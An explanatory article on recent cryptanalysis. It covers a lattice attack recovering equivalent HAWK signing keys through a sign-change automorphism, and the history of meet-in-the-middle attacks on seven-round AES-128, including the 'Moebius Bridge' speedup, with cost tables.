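Van Gent and Pulles had shown what an attacker could do with one more automorphism of HAWK's lattice, but knew of no way to find one. Straznickas and Weis compute one from the public key. Their main theorem covers every version of HAWK in which n, the number of coefficients in each polynomial, is a power of two and at least four. They prove, without any unproven assumption about how lattices behave, that an attacker can obtain an equivalent secret key in a polynomial number of steps, given a way to solve the shortest vector problem in dimension n/2 + 1. For HAWK-512, that dimension is 257.

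The attacker uses the public key to construct a new n-dimensional lattice, finds its shortest vectors, and turns one of them into a key that can sign.

### A symmetry in the hidden coordinates

The attack starts from the sign change that replaces X with −X. This is an obvious symmetry of the ordinary grid. In HAWK-512 it flips the sign of 512 of the 1,024 coordinates and leaves the rest alone, so no length changes. The equivalent in the plane is a reflection in one of the axes.

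The attacker, however, sees the grid through the unknown basis B instead of in the ordinary coordinates, and measures lengths with the public table Q. Replacing X with −X in these public coordinates gives the wrong lengths, because it also turns Q into a different table. To get a true symmetry, the attacker must then multiply by a particular two-by-two table V. In the ordinary coordinates, the two operations together are just the sign change.

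The correction is V = B⁻¹τ(B), where B is the secret key and τ(B) is B with X replaced by −X. Multiplying B on the right by V therefore gives τ(B). For example, take a toy key with n = 4, so that its polynomials have four coefficients and X⁴ = −1. If B has rows (1, X) and (0, 1), then τ(B) has rows (1, −X) and (0, 1), and V has rows (1, −2X) and (0, 1).

This formula for V requires the secret key. The new idea in the attack is a way to find V without it.

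### A lattice that anyone can compute

V satisfies two conditions that an attacker can write down. First, changing the signs in V gives its inverse. In the toy example, the sign change produces the table with rows (1, 2X) and (0, 1), and multiplying by it undoes V. Second, using V as a change of basis turns the public key Q into its sign-changed copy, which the attacker can compute instantly from Q.

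Inverses and products of unknowns usually make equations hard to solve in whole numbers, but the attacker can avoid both here. Because the two-by-two table V has determinant 1, its inverse can be written without division by swapping the two diagonal entries and changing the sign of the other two. This substitution turns both conditions into linear equations whose coefficients come from the public key. The sum of two solutions is also a solution, so the whole-number solutions form a lattice, which Straznickas and Weis call the τ-cocycle lattice. Standard methods find a basis for it in polynomial time.

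For HAWK-512, V consists of four polynomials with 512 coefficients each, which gives 2,048 unknowns. The equations leave 512 independent directions, so V is a point in a 512-dimensional lattice. The designers expected an attacker to work in a lattice with twice as many dimensions.

V is also one of the shortest nonzero solutions. The length of a solution here depends on its determinant, and a determinant of 1 gives the smallest length a nonzero solution can have. This holds for every key. Longer secret polynomials make ordinary lattice reduction harder up to a point, but they wouldn't hide V.

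In HAWK-512, 514 solutions share this minimum length, and only V and −V lead directly to the key. The attacker can identify them by checking which coefficients are odd. Changing the sign of a whole number changes it by an even amount, so B and τ(B) have odd coefficients in the same places. V therefore has exactly two odd coefficients, the constant terms on its diagonal. The toy lattice has six shortest vectors. The attacker can reject the one with rows (1, 0) and (X³, 1) because its X³ coefficient is odd. V passes because its only nonzero coefficient besides the two diagonal constants is −2.

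### Why dimension n/2 + 1 is enough

The shape of the new lattice determines how hard it is to find its shortest vectors. Different public keys give different equations, but for a given n the resulting lattices all have the same shape. Straznickas and Weis prove this with a length-preserving map from the lattice of any key to the lattice of the trivial key, whose rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The attacker can't compute this map, which depends on B, but only needs to know that it exists to work out the shape from the trivial key.

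That shape is a grid with two spacings. In HAWK-512, after rescaling, the spacing is 1 along 257 of the grid's perpendicular directions and √2 along the other 255. The 256 odd powers of X each contribute a direction of length 1, and the constant 1 contributes one more, which is the "+ 1" in n/2 + 1. Each of the remaining directions combines two powers of X, so by Pythagoras its length is √2.

Ducas's algorithm for finding the axes of a rotated grid requires solving SVP in slightly more than half the grid's dimension. That dimension was too large to threaten HAWK in the original 1,024-dimensional lattice, but in a 512-dimensional lattice it is only 257.

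The algorithm divides the basis vectors into a front part and a back part, each with 256 vectors for HAWK-512. In every round, it solves one SVP in the back part and another in the front part extended by one vector. It uses the results to exchange vectors across the boundary, which reduces the volume that the front part spans. The square of that volume is always a positive whole number, so it can't shrink forever. When it reaches 1, the front part spans an ordinary grid, and the attacker can read off the axes.

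Ducas proved that every round makes progress on an ordinary grid, but the proof fails when there are two spacings. Straznickas and Weis give an example in which the SVP computation in the back part makes no progress. They show that in such cases the computation in the front part makes up for it, and that each full round reduces the squared volume by at least one part in 257. Their argument builds on 2024 work by Bambury and Nguyen, who studied the combined effect of the two computations on a broader family of lattices.

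### From the automorphism to a signing key

Once the attacker has V, changing the signs and then multiplying by V gives them a new automorphism. Applying it twice returns every point to its place. As van Gent and Pulles had proposed, the attacker then looks at the points that the automorphism doesn't move. In the hidden coordinates, these are the points whose polynomials contain only even powers of X, since the sign change has no effect on them.

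The fixed points form a 512-dimensional lattice. For this automorphism, Straznickas and Weis identify the lattice exactly as an ordinary grid with a single spacing, whose axes are the columns of B⁻¹, possibly multiplied by an even power of X. The attacker can therefore use Ducas's algorithm a second time, again without solving SVP above dimension 257.

In the toy example, the automorphism leaves (1, 0) and (−X, 1) unchanged. The sign change turns the second vector into (X, 1), and multiplying by V then gives (X − 2X, 1) = (−X, 1). A table with these two vectors as its columns is the inverse of the secret key B, so inverting it gives B.

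With a real key, the attacker may choose different axes from the owner's or take them in a different order. The resulting key differs from the owner's but works just as well for signing.

### Known parts and new ones

In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, a workshop talk less than three weeks after the announcement, Saarinen (2026) remarked that the HAWK team had already known most of the attack's ingredients well. The last two steps use earlier results by Ducas and Pulles, both HAWK designers, and the sign change is standard algebra.

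The new parts are the 512-dimensional lattice, the proof of its shape and the proof that Ducas's algorithm works on it. Earlier attacks used complex conjugation where this one uses the sign change. Straznickas and Weis worked out that with conjugation, one of the two conditions rules out fewer solutions, and the lattice for HAWK-512 has 768 dimensions instead of 512.

A second paper suggests how far conjugation alone can go. *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk* (Mureau and Pellet-Mary, 2026), submitted two days after Anthropic's announcement, uses quaternion algebras to reach lattices of the same 768-dimensional shape. Its attack on HAWK-512 needs SVP in dimension 385, compared with 513 for Ducas's algorithm on the original lattice. By the usual rule of thumb, each SVP computation in dimension 385 still takes about 2^37 times as much work as one in dimension 257.

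HAWK's number field has one other symmetry that undoes itself, which replaces X with −1/X, but it gives a lattice of the same size as the sign change does, so it offers no improvement. Symmetries that must be applied more than twice to return to the start don't allow the substitution for the inverse that makes the equations linear. Straznickas and Weis also tried to halve the dimension again by using smaller blocks, but the algorithm can get stuck before it finishes. The lattice has algebraic structure that the attack doesn't use, and they leave open whether someone could exploit it.

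### What the attack costs

For HAWK-512, one SVP computation in dimension 257 takes about 2^86 gates, and the attack needs at most 2^21.9 (about 3.9 million) such computations. The total is therefore at most about 2^107.9 gates, which rounds to 2^108.

Compared with the designers' estimate of 2^150, the new attack may need several thousand times as many SVP computations, but each takes about 36 quadrillion times less computation. Overall, the attack takes at least four trillion times less computation.

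| | HAWK-512 | HAWK-1024 |
|---|---|---|
| Block size in the designers' estimate | 452 | 940 |
| SVP dimension in the new attack | 257 | 513 |
| Gates per SVP computation, before | 2^141 | 2^278 |
| Gates per SVP computation, new attack | 2^86 | 2^158 |
| Total gates, before | 2^150 | 2^288 |
| Total gates, new attack, upper bound | 2^108 | 2^182 |
| Total gates, new attack, heuristic estimate | 2^80.8 | 2^146.5 |

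Comparing 2^150 with 2^108 understates the improvement. The designers' figure of 2^150 is based on a low count of SVP computations, 512, while 2^108 is based on 3.9 million, a worst case chosen so that the theorem holds for every key.

The last row of the table applies the designers' approach to both sides. It assumes that ordinary lattice reduction will find a shortest vector of the new lattice about as early as experience suggests, at a block size of 205 for HAWK-512 and 432 for HAWK-1024. It again counts 512 and 1,024 SVP computations, respectively. HAWK-512 falls from 2^150 to 2^80.8, losing nearly half its bits of security, and HAWK-1024 falls from 2^288 to 2^146.5.

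These estimates are less certain than the upper bounds. The formula behind them can be off by about ten in the block size, or 2.4 bits, and that margin comes from comparisons on HAWK's original lattice, not the new one. Still, the computation a capable attacker would face is probably closer to 2^80.8 than to 2^108, since lattice reduction usually does much better than its worst case.

Neither set of figures counts memory access, which can add considerably to the work in attacks of this size. The upper bounds also depend partly on heuristics. The theorem, which doesn't rely on heuristics, limits the number and dimension of the SVP computations, but the figure of 2^86 gates for each one comes from a model of how fast the best practical algorithms run. With an SVP algorithm whose running time is fully proven, the exponent for HAWK-512 would be around 257, which is far too high to be of much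 use in judging the scheme's real security.

### Two sets of figures for HAWK-256

Anthropic's announcement reports an improvement for HAWK-256 from 2^64 to 2^38, and The Hacker News (2026) repeated those numbers. They differ from the paper's table of attack complexities, which lists an improvement from 2^62 to 2^38 by one measure and from 2^74 to 2^52 by another.

The 2^38 in the announcement matches the paper's first measure, a rule of thumb called Core-SVP, which gives 2^(0.292β) for block size β. The new attack on HAWK-256 needs dimension 129, and 0.292 × 129 is about 38. The same rule applied to the designers' block size of 211 gives about 2^62, not 2^64.

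The 64 most likely comes from HAWK's specification, in which Bos and colleagues rated the security of HAWK-256 at "around 64 bits". That was a rough target for a challenge version, not the result of the formula, so the announcement seems to compare a design target with a calculated attack complexity. The difference is small, only two bits or a factor of four, and the paper's figures of 2^62 and 2^38 would have been just as impressive.

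The paper's other measure is the number of gates. The paper's four HAWK-256 figures are all for a single SVP computation, so they aren't directly comparable with the HAWK-512 totals of 2^150 and 2^108.

Anthropic also writes that Mythos Preview demonstrated the complexity of 2^38. The experiment showed that the attack works, but it took far more than 2^38 basic operations in the everyday sense. A 96-core server running at two to three billion clock cycles per second per core completes between 2^51 and 2^52 cycles during the recovery.

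### Recovering HAWK-256 keys

Straznickas and Weis tested the attack on two HAWK-256 public keys that they made with the designers' key generator, and every attempt succeeded. They ran the attack twice on one of the keys and got two different working secret keys. According to The Hacker News, the released program should take about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server.

The program follows the three steps of the theorem but replaces the guaranteed algorithms with faster ones that usually work. It first computes the new lattice, which has 256 dimensions for HAWK-256. After ordinary lattice reduction, it runs a sieve, which collects a huge number of lattice vectors and combines them to get shorter ones. The sieve takes most of the running time and never has to go above dimension 118.

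This lattice has 258 shortest vectors, and only V and −V are directly useful. A sieve typically finds a few of the 258 long before it finds them all, so waiting for V or −V could waste a lot of time. The program can instead take any two of the shortest vectors that aren't opposites of each other. Together they give another set of linear equations, which reduces the lattice to 128 dimensions. V and −V are the only shortest vectors in this smaller lattice, and they are easy to find there.

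The program also takes a shortcut in the last step. The fixed points of the automorphism correspond to polynomials with only even powers of X, so the program can treat them as a smaller HAWK key with n = 128. It attacks that key in the same way to get one with n = 64, and continues down to n = 4. Each level is much easier than the one before. The theorem doesn't rely on this descent, which Straznickas and Weis have not proved always works.

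A HAWK-256 secret key is normally 96 bytes, because it stores a random seed from which the owner's software regenerates f and g. The attack can't recover the seed, so it produces a 592-byte key with the polynomials written out. The program tests this key by signing a message and checking the signature with the designers' reference software.

The same program recovered keys from smaller test versions. On a single processor core, it took 0.7 seconds for n = 16, 1.4 seconds for n = 32, 19 seconds for n = 64 and 8.6 minutes for n = 128. The HAWK-256 run took about 355 core-hours, roughly 2,500 times as much work as for n = 128, though the comparison isn't exact because the smaller versions didn't need a sieve. If the attack took polynomial time, each doubling of n would multiply the work by about the same factor, but here the factor rises from 2 to 14, then 27, then 2,500.

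### Where the attack stops

Straznickas and Weis did not attempt HAWK-512, and their released program accepts only HAWK-256 keys. The attack still takes exponential time, so it remains impractical against the larger versions.

The attack doesn't work on Falcon, even though Falcon uses the same polynomials as HAWK, including the symmetry that replaces X with −X. HAWK publishes the inner products of its secret basis, which provide one of the two conditions on V. Falcon publishes only the quotient of two secret polynomials, with its coefficients reduced modulo a fixed number q. Many secret bases with different inner products give the same quotient, so an attacker can't write down that condition. Without it, the lattice has twice as many dimensions and is no easier to attack than the original.

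A second obstacle is the determinant of the secret basis, which is 1 in HAWK and q in Falcon. A determinant of 1 makes V as short as a solution can be. The corresponding table for Falcon is so long that it wouldn't stand out from the other vectors in the lattice. The short pair of secret polynomials, which attacks on Falcon usually target, is easier to find than this table. Anthropic says the attack doesn't affect any other NIST signature candidate or lattice cryptography in general.

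The attack also depends on the choice of polynomials. In HAWK-512, multiplying any polynomial by X 1,024 times returns the original polynomial. Another scheme could use a number system in which this takes a different number of multiplications, m. If m is a power of an odd prime, or twice such a power, complex conjugation is the only symmetry that undoes itself, so the attack has no suitable symmetry to use. For most other values of m, a suitable symmetry exists. Straznickas and Weis have proved their theorem only for powers of two, but small calculations for cases such as four times a prime suggest that the attack would work about as well there.

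Even the number systems that escape aren't entirely safe for a scheme like HAWK, because an attacker can still build the larger lattice from complex conjugation. By the paper's estimate, this lowers the required block size by about 28%.

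## Attacks on seven-round AES from 2008 to 2025

Cryptanalysts could attack seven rounds of AES-128 before NIST made the cipher its standard, but their method was barely faster than trying every key. The attack that Mythos Preview improved in 2026 uses a more effective method, which three teams developed between 2008 and 2013.

### One round of AES

AES arranges the 16 bytes of a block in a square of four rows and four columns. NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* divides each round into four steps:

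1. Byte substitution applies the S-box to every byte.
2. The row shift moves the second, third and fourth rows one, two and three places to the left. Bytes that leave the square on one side come back in on the other.
3. The column mix replaces each byte with a weighted sum of the four bytes in its column.
4. Key addition adds a 16-byte round key, which AES computes from the main key.

The cipher also adds a round key before the first round, and it leaves out the column mix in the last.

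The S-box takes the reciprocal of its input and then applies an affine map, which means applying a linear map and then adding a constant. For example, the reciprocal of 83 is 202, because the two multiply to 1 in AES's arithmetic. The linear map turns 202 into 142, and adding the constant 99 bit by bit gives 237.

Without the S-box, an attacker could write the whole cipher as a system of linear equations and solve it for the key. The S-box also makes it hard to follow the difference between two blocks through the cipher. Key addition leaves a difference unchanged, because both blocks receive the same key, and the row shift and column mix change it predictably. But the S-box's effect on a difference depends on the actual bytes, which the attacker doesn't know.

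Differences also spread quickly. If two blocks differ in one byte, they differ in four bytes after one round and usually in all 16 after two.

### The margin of the full cipher

In *Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES*, Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger (2011) published the first key-recovery attack on all ten rounds of AES-128. It takes 2^126.1 encryptions, which is nearly four times as fast as trying all 2^128 keys. A later version takes 2^125.87. These attacks still go through every key, but save time by recomputing only some of the rounds for each one. In *Review of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, a report for NIST, Mouha (2021) explains that this approach can gain only a small constant factor.

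Cryptanalysts still base the three-round safety margin of AES-128 on the seven-round attacks, which are much faster than brute force. According to Kara's *New Security Proofs and Complexity Records for Advanced Encryption Standard*, formal proofs had covered only two kinds of attack, and the consensus that AES is secure came from decades of work on versions with fewer rounds.

### A table of everything four rounds can do

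The designers of AES already knew of a pattern in three-round AES. If 256 blocks agree in 15 bytes and have every possible value in the remaining one, then after three rounds the 256 values at any byte position add up to zero. An attacker can use this to break six rounds.

Demirci and Selçuk, in *A Meet-in-the-Middle Attack on 8-Round AES* (2008), looked at the whole list of 256 values instead of its sum. They proved that 25 bytes determine the entire list at a given position after four rounds, so at most 2^200 of the 2^2048 possible lists of 256 bytes can occur there.

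Most of these 25 bytes are values the attacker needs to follow differences through the S-box. In the first of the four rounds, only one byte varies. It takes all 256 values before the S-box, so it also takes all 256 after it, and the attacker needs no further information. In the second round, four bytes vary, and in the third, all 16. In the fourth, only the four bytes that feed into the chosen output byte matter. These add up to 24 bytes, which the attacker has to know for only one of the 256 blocks. The 25th byte turns the resulting differences back into values.

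To attack seven rounds, Demirci and Selçuk put these four rounds in the middle, with one round before them and two after. The attacker first computes all 2^200 lists and stores them in a table. The attacker then obtains the encryptions of 2^32 chosen plaintexts under the unknown key and guesses ten key bytes, just enough to undo the outer rounds for one byte. If the guess is right, the resulting list is in the table. A wrong guess also gives a match with probability about 2^−1848.

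The attack is no use against AES-128, because computing the table takes far more work than trying all 2^128 keys. It works on seven and eight rounds of AES-256, where brute force would mean trying 2^256 keys. It also works on seven rounds of AES-192 if the attacker stores only part of the table and repeats the attack on new data until one of the stored lists turns up.

Orhun Kara then found that the attacker can save one byte by comparing the differences between the entries of a list instead of the entries themselves, because an unknown constant cancels. Derbez and Fouque, in *Exhausting Demirci-Selçuk Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks against Reduced-Round AES*, explain that the attacker can use this either to shrink the table or to guess one fewer key byte. An S-box lies between the two unknown bytes, so cancelling one doesn't cancel the other. The later attacks used the trick to shrink the table,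 so they still had to guess the key byte.

### Lists without an order

Dunkelman, Keller and Shamir (2010), in *Improved Single-Key Attacks on 8-round AES*, removed a different guess, that of one byte of the round key that AES adds just before the four middle rounds. The attacker needs this byte only to put the 256 blocks in the right order.

A smaller example with four inputs, numbered 0 to 3, shows how to avoid this. Suppose the middle rounds turn them into 7, 2, 7 and 5. The unknown key value, also between 0 and 3, rearranges the inputs before they get there:

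| Key value | List the attacker sees |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7, 2, 7, 5 |
| 1 | 2, 7, 5, 7 |
| 2 | 7, 5, 7, 2 |
| 3 | 5, 7, 2, 7 |

An attacker with a table of ordered lists has to try all four key values. But every row contains one 2, one 5 and two 7s, so one lookup is enough if the table records only how often each number occurs. A collection that ignores order but keeps repetitions is called a multiset, and here it serves as a fingerprint shared by all four key values.

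In AES, using a multiset instead of an ordered list reduces the number of guesses by a factor of 256. The multiset discards the order of the 256 bytes, but two random lists have the same multiset with a probability below 2^−467, so false matches still hardly ever happen. A multiset also fits into 512 bits, compared with 2,048 for an ordered list.

### Pairs of blocks that almost agree again

The table was still far too large for AES-128. Dunkelman and colleagues reduced it by storing only multisets from blocks that have a partner differing in one byte at the start of the middle rounds and one byte at the end. In between, the difference spreads to four bytes, then to all 16, and shrinks back to four.

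This pattern leaves the 16 bytes in the middle with about 2^64 possible values instead of 2^128. The attacker can work forwards from the beginning to limit the difference entering the 16 S-boxes to at most 2^32 values, and backwards from the end to limit the difference leaving them to at most 2^32. This gives at most 2^64 pairs of differences. Each pair allows one value per byte on average, because about half of all combinations of input and output differences are impossible for the S-box and nearly all the others allow two values.

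With Kara's saving, 24 bytes determine each table entry, so the table would have 2^192 entries. The restriction cuts this to 2^128. Half of these are duplicates, because either block of a pair can be the starting point for the same multiset, so 2^127 remain.

The smaller table requires more data. Suitable pairs are rare and the attacker can't observe the middle rounds directly, so in the basic attack they must collect 2^113 chosen plaintexts and test the pairs that look promising. Dunkelman and colleagues traded memory for data and time, which brought all three to 2^116.

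The 2010 attack was the first in the meet-in-the-middle line started by Demirci and Selçuk to work on AES-128. Nasr and Carlini incorrectly call it the first attack on seven-round AES-128 to beat exhaustive search. The method from before AES became a standard was already barely faster than exhaustive search, and a 2008 attack of a different type had reached 2^117.2.

### From 24 bytes to ten

In *Improved Key Recovery Attacks on Reduced-Round AES in the Single-Key Setting* (2013), Derbez, Fouque and Jean noticed that many entries in the 2010 table could never occur. Dunkelman and colleagues had restricted the 16 middle bytes but let the other eight vary freely because they depend on the unknown key. Derbez and colleagues showed that the same pattern of differences also restricts those eight.

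They start with five bytes at each end of the middle rounds, one for the difference and four for the actual values at the S-boxes it reaches next. From these, the attacker calculates the differences entering and leaving the 16 middle S-boxes, which together give the 16 bytes in between. Ten bytes thus determine all 24, and the table shrinks from 2^127 entries to 2^80.

Memory was no longer the main problem, but the attack still needed 2^113 plaintexts. Derbez and colleagues reduced that number by using larger groups of related plaintexts, since the number of pairs in a group grows with the square of its size. A group of 2^32 plaintexts contains about 2^63 pairs, and a group of 2^64 contains about 2^127. To use the larger groups, they allowed the blocks of a pair to differ in two bytes instead of one early in the encryption. The attack then needs 2^41 groups of 2^64 plaintexts, or 2^105 plaintexts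 in total. The extra byte enlarges the table to 2^88 entries, which take up 2^90 blocks of memory.

More pairs also pass the first test, and their number determines the running time. The attacker must examine 2^72 pairs, each with 2^24 possible guesses for nine key bytes in the outer rounds. Nine bytes would normally allow 2^72 guesses, but the differences in the pair rule out most values for eight of them. The ninth can still have any of its 256 values, and the Möbius Bridge later removed the need to guess it. For every guess, the attacker partly decrypts 256 blocks, each taking about 1/32 of the work of an encryption. The total is 2^72 × 2^24 × 2^8 ÷ 2^5 = 2^99 encryptions.

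Derbez and Fouque also wrote a program that systematically searched this whole family of attacks. It found the 2013 attacks again and improved on those against eight rounds of AES-192 and AES-256, but not on the 2^99 attack against seven-round AES-128. The program's equation solver treats the output of an S-box as a separate unknown and doesn't use the S-box's formula. That is probably why it couldn't have found the Möbius Bridge, which depends on that formula.

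### Attacks by elimination

The 2008 attack that reached 2^117.2 uses a rival approach, impossible differentials. Certain differences between two blocks at the start of the middle rounds can never lead to certain others at the end. The attacker guesses key bytes in the outer rounds and uses them to calculate these differences for real pairs of blocks. If a guess implies an impossible combination of differences for any pair, the guess is wrong. With enough pairs, the attacker can eliminate nearly all the wrong guesses and test the guesses that remain.

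Leurent and Pernot's *New Representations of the AES Key Schedule* (2021) improved the last part of this attack. After the elimination, the attacker knows possible values for some bytes of the first two round keys and the last one, and has to find complete keys that fit them. The paper showed that the procedure AES-128 uses to derive its round keys splits into four independent calculations on four bytes each, which nobody had described in more than 20 years of analysis. Using this structure, the attacker can find the complete keys with much less computation. The attacker can therefore stop eliminating earlier, when about one wrong guess in three million is left, and needs less data. The time, data and memory required each fell by a little more than half compared with the version Leurent and Pernot started from.

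### Comparing the costs

Cryptanalysts usually measure time in encryptions, data in plaintexts with their ciphertexts, and memory in 16-byte blocks. The table shows the time, data and memory needed to attack seven-round AES-128.

| Attack | Data | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dunkelman and colleagues, 2010 | 2^116 | 2^116 | 2^116 |
| Derbez and colleagues, 2013 | 2^105 | 2^99 | 2^90 |
| The same, with less data | 2^97 | 2^99 | 2^98 |
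| Leurent and Pernot, 2021 | 2^104.9 | 2^110.9 | 2^71.9 |

A single column is a poor measure of an attack, because an attacker can often reduce one requirement by increasing another. Someone who had encrypted the same block under all 2^128 keys and stored the results could later look up a key almost instantly, but the preparation would take as much work as a brute-force search. The search phase of Demirci and Selçuk's attack takes only 2^72 encryptions, far fewer than any attack in the table, but it requires 2^206 blocks of memory.

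The attack in the last row of the table is slower than the 2013 attack but uses about 280,000 times less memory. The memory saving could well matter more to a real attacker, since storing 2^90 blocks would take about a quadrillion 20-terabyte hard drives.

Published figures aren't always comparable either. Mouha warns that authors calculate complexity in different ways and that their attacks may have different chances of success. Some figures are also wrong. Leurent and Pernot found that an earlier impossible-differential attack, listed at 2^106.88, takes about 2^113, roughly 70 times as long. Nobody can run these attacks, so testing doesn't reveal such mistakes.

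The 2013 attack's running time has a similar problem. The 2^99 figure covers only the attacker's calculations, not the 2^105 encryptions needed to produce the data. Derbez and colleagues included those encryptions when they gave the time for a simpler version of their attack. Leurent and Pernot also include them, so they list the main 2013 attack at 2^105. The July 2026 attack needs the same number of plaintexts, so by that count it also takes 2^105, and the 2013 variant that uses less data is faster than both.

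## The new attack on seven-round AES-128

For each promising pair of plaintexts, the 2013 attack by Derbez and colleagues tries 2^24 guesses for nine key bytes. The Möbius Bridge removes the need to guess the ninth byte, which has 256 possible values, leaving 2^16 guesses per pair.

The multisets introduced in 2010 had already removed the need to guess a key byte just before the four middle rounds, because that byte only changes the order of the values. The ninth byte comes after the middle rounds, on the other side of an S-box, and changes the values themselves.

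### The key byte behind the S-box

The table describes one byte as it leaves the four middle rounds. The next round puts this byte through the S-box and adds key material. With the eight guessed key bytes, an attacker can decrypt from the ciphertext back only to the S-box output, with the ninth key byte still added to it. The 2013 attack tries all 256 values of the ninth key byte, undoes the S-box each time and looks up the result in the table.

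Nasr and Carlini explain how to avoid this by using the S-box's formula, which takes a reciprocal, applies a linear map and adds a constant. The designers of AES chose the reciprocal because it gives provable resistance to differential cryptanalysis. A simple formula also reassured users that nobody had hidden a weakness in an arbitrary-looking table.

To illustrate the method with ordinary numbers, suppose the S-box only takes reciprocals and its hidden inputs are 6, 7, 8 and 9. The attacker sees 1/6, 1/7, 1/8 and 1/9, each with the same unknown key value added. Subtracting each of the last three from the first removes the key value and leaves 1/42, 1/24 and 1/18. The attacker then takes reciprocals to get 42, 24 and 18.

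The hidden values depend on the key, so the attacker can't put them in the table, but can calculate how much the others differ from the first. The differences are 1, 2 and 3, and their reciprocals are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. The first hidden value is 6. Multiplying the reciprocals by its square, 36, and adding 6 gives 42, 24 and 18, the numbers from the other side.

The same relation holds in AES's arithmetic, where the attacker has 255 differences instead of three. If d is one of the differences behind the table and s is the first hidden value, the matching number on the attacker's side is g = s²/d + s. The subtraction cancels both the S-box's constant and the key byte, and the attacker can reverse the linear map. The formula is a Möbius transformation of d, which gives the bridge its name.

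The attacker still has one unknown byte, s instead of the key byte, but s scales all 255 reciprocals by the same factor and shifts them all by the same amount.

### Cancelling the scale and the shift

A ratio of differences stays the same when all the numbers are shifted by the same amount or multiplied by the same factor. In the example, the attacker can calculate (42 − 24)/(24 − 18) = 3, and the same calculation with the table's numbers gives (1 − 1/2)/(1/2 − 1/3) = 3. If the hidden values had been 12, 13, 14 and 15, the attacker would have had 156, 84 and 60, and the ratio would still be 3. The attacker can therefore compare the two sides without knowing s. Bao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *The Cross-ratio Property and Its Use for Cryptanalysis of Round-reduced AES*, use the S-box's reciprocal in a related way against the same 2013 attack.

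A single ratio doesn't work in the real attack because the two sides list their values in different orders. The order depends on the key byte that multisets let the attacker avoid guessing, and guessing it would multiply the work by 256, cancelling the entire saving. The attacker could calculate the ratio for every choice of two pairs and compare the complete collections, but each lookup would involve about 500 million such choices.

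Sums don't depend on order, so the attacker can add up the differences between all pairs of values. In the example, the three differences are 18, 6 and 24, which add up to 48, and their squares add up to 936. For the table, the differences are 1/2, 1/6 and 2/3, which add up to 4/3, and their squares add up to 13/18. The square of the sum divided by the sum of the squares is 32/13 in both cases.

The attack on AES uses higher powers of the differences because their plain sum is always zero, since each of the 255 values occurs in 254 pairs and two equal bytes cancel when added. The sum of the squares is also zero, but powers such as the seventh and the eleventh avoid this. Multiplying every difference by s² multiplies the sum of seventh powers by s^14 and the sum of eleventh powers by s^22. The attacker raises the first sum to the eleventh power and the second to the seventh, so that both carry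 the factor s^154, and divides one by the other to cancel that factor. Using 13 different powers, the attacker gets 12 such one-byte ratios, which together form the fingerprint.

A wrong guess sometimes matches a table entry by chance. For each match, the attacker rebuilds the full list of 255 differences from data stored with the entry and checks whether a single value of s connects the two sides. With the 12-byte fingerprint, there would be about 2^80 false matches, but rejecting them all takes only about 2^84 encryptions. The attacker learns s from the genuine match and uses it to find the ninth key byte. Finding the rest of the key then takes about 2^45 encryptions, a negligible number.

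### Exceptions and limits

Because AES leaves zero as zero when it takes reciprocals, the formula for g fails for about two of the 255 values on average. The errors cancel if their number is even. If it is odd, which happens about half the time, the two fingerprints differ and the attacker would miss the right key. To prevent this, both sides also calculate a second version of the fingerprint with an extra zero in the list, and one of the two versions will match. This doubles the number of table entries to 2^89. The method still fails if s is zero, which happens once in 256 cases, so the attacker needs slightly more data.

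The same method can't remove any of the other eight guesses. Only one S-box separates the ninth byte from the value in the table, but the others also pass through at least one column mix, which combines four bytes and breaks the pattern of one scale and one shift.

### From half a million lookups to 388

Cryptanalysts in this field measure work in table lookups and count 160 lookups as one encryption, because ten-round AES uses its S-box 160 times. The 2013 attack runs its innermost loop 2^96 times, with 1,280 lookups per pass, for a total of 2^99 encryptions. The bridge reduces the number of passes to 2^88. If each pass still took 1,280 lookups, the total would be exactly 2^91 encryptions.

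But a list of 255 values has 32,385 pairs, and the attacker needs 13 different powers of each pair's difference. Computing these directly takes about 2^19 (roughly half a million) lookups per fingerprint. The total would then be 2^99.7, slightly more than for the 2013 attack.

The largest reduction in work comes from an algebraic shortcut that also works with ordinary numbers. The sum of the squared differences between 42, 24 and 18 was 936. The same total can be calculated without pairs, as three times the sum of the numbers' squares (3 × 2,664) minus the square of their sum (7,056). Similar formulas let the attacker replace sums over pairs of bytes with sums over single bytes. A small precomputed table lists all the necessary powers of each byte in one row, so one lookup per byte updates every sum. Each fingerprint then takes 1,690 lookups.

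The attacker can avoid repeated work in two further ways. One is to go through the guesses in an order in which each differs from the last in only one choice, so most of the previous calculation still applies. The other is to store pieces of the partial decryption that many guesses share.

The last saving comes from a different fingerprint, which Nasr and Carlini call χ-canonicalization. Each side converts its values to a standard form instead of cancelling the scale and shift. With ordinary numbers, one could subtract the smallest value and then divide by the largest that remains. This turns both 42, 24 and 18 and the table's 1, 1/2 and 1/3 into 1, 1/4 and 0. In AES's arithmetic, scaling doesn't preserve which byte is smallest or largest, so the attacker calculates the standard scale and shift from sums of powers. The fingerprint is the first 13 bytes of a 256-bit record that shows which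 byte values occur an odd number of times.

The table shows the cost as the attacker adds each improvement to the ones before it.

| Version | Lookups per pass | Encryptions in total |
|---|---|---|
| Derbez and colleagues, 2013 (2^96 passes) | 1,280 | 2^99 |
| Bridge with all pairs (2^88 passes) | about 2^19 | 2^99.7 |
| Sums over single bytes | 1,690 | 2^91.4 |
| Better order of guesses | 973 | 2^90.6 |
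| Stored partial decryptions | 540 | 2^89.75 |
| Second fingerprint | 395 | 2^89.30 |
| Small extra table for its final step | 388 | 2^89.28 |

The second fingerprint also corrects a weakness in the first. Nasr and Carlini generated three billion random lists and checked how often the lists' fingerprints agreed. In the version with the extra zero, the first six bytes almost determined the seventh. They estimate that the 12 bytes therefore contain only about 85 bits of information, but the attack needs about 91. The lower estimate of the speedup doesn't depend on this weaker fingerprint, because using the second one without the other late savings gives 2^91.3.

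### What the speedup measures

Going from 2^99 to 2^91.4 makes the calculation about 190 times faster, and going to 2^89.3 makes it about 830 times faster. Anthropic rounded this to "between 200 and 800 times". The lower figure includes only the savings from the bridge and the sums over single bytes, while the higher one includes every saving in the table. Nasr and Carlini recommend the lower figure to readers who distrust the more detailed accounting.

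The bridge accounts for at most a factor of 256. The rest comes from a more efficient program, and the 2013 attack could use some of the same optimizations. The totals also exclude the work of building the table. With all the optimizations, that takes about 2^88.7 more encryptions, which would raise the total from 2^89.3 to about 2^90.

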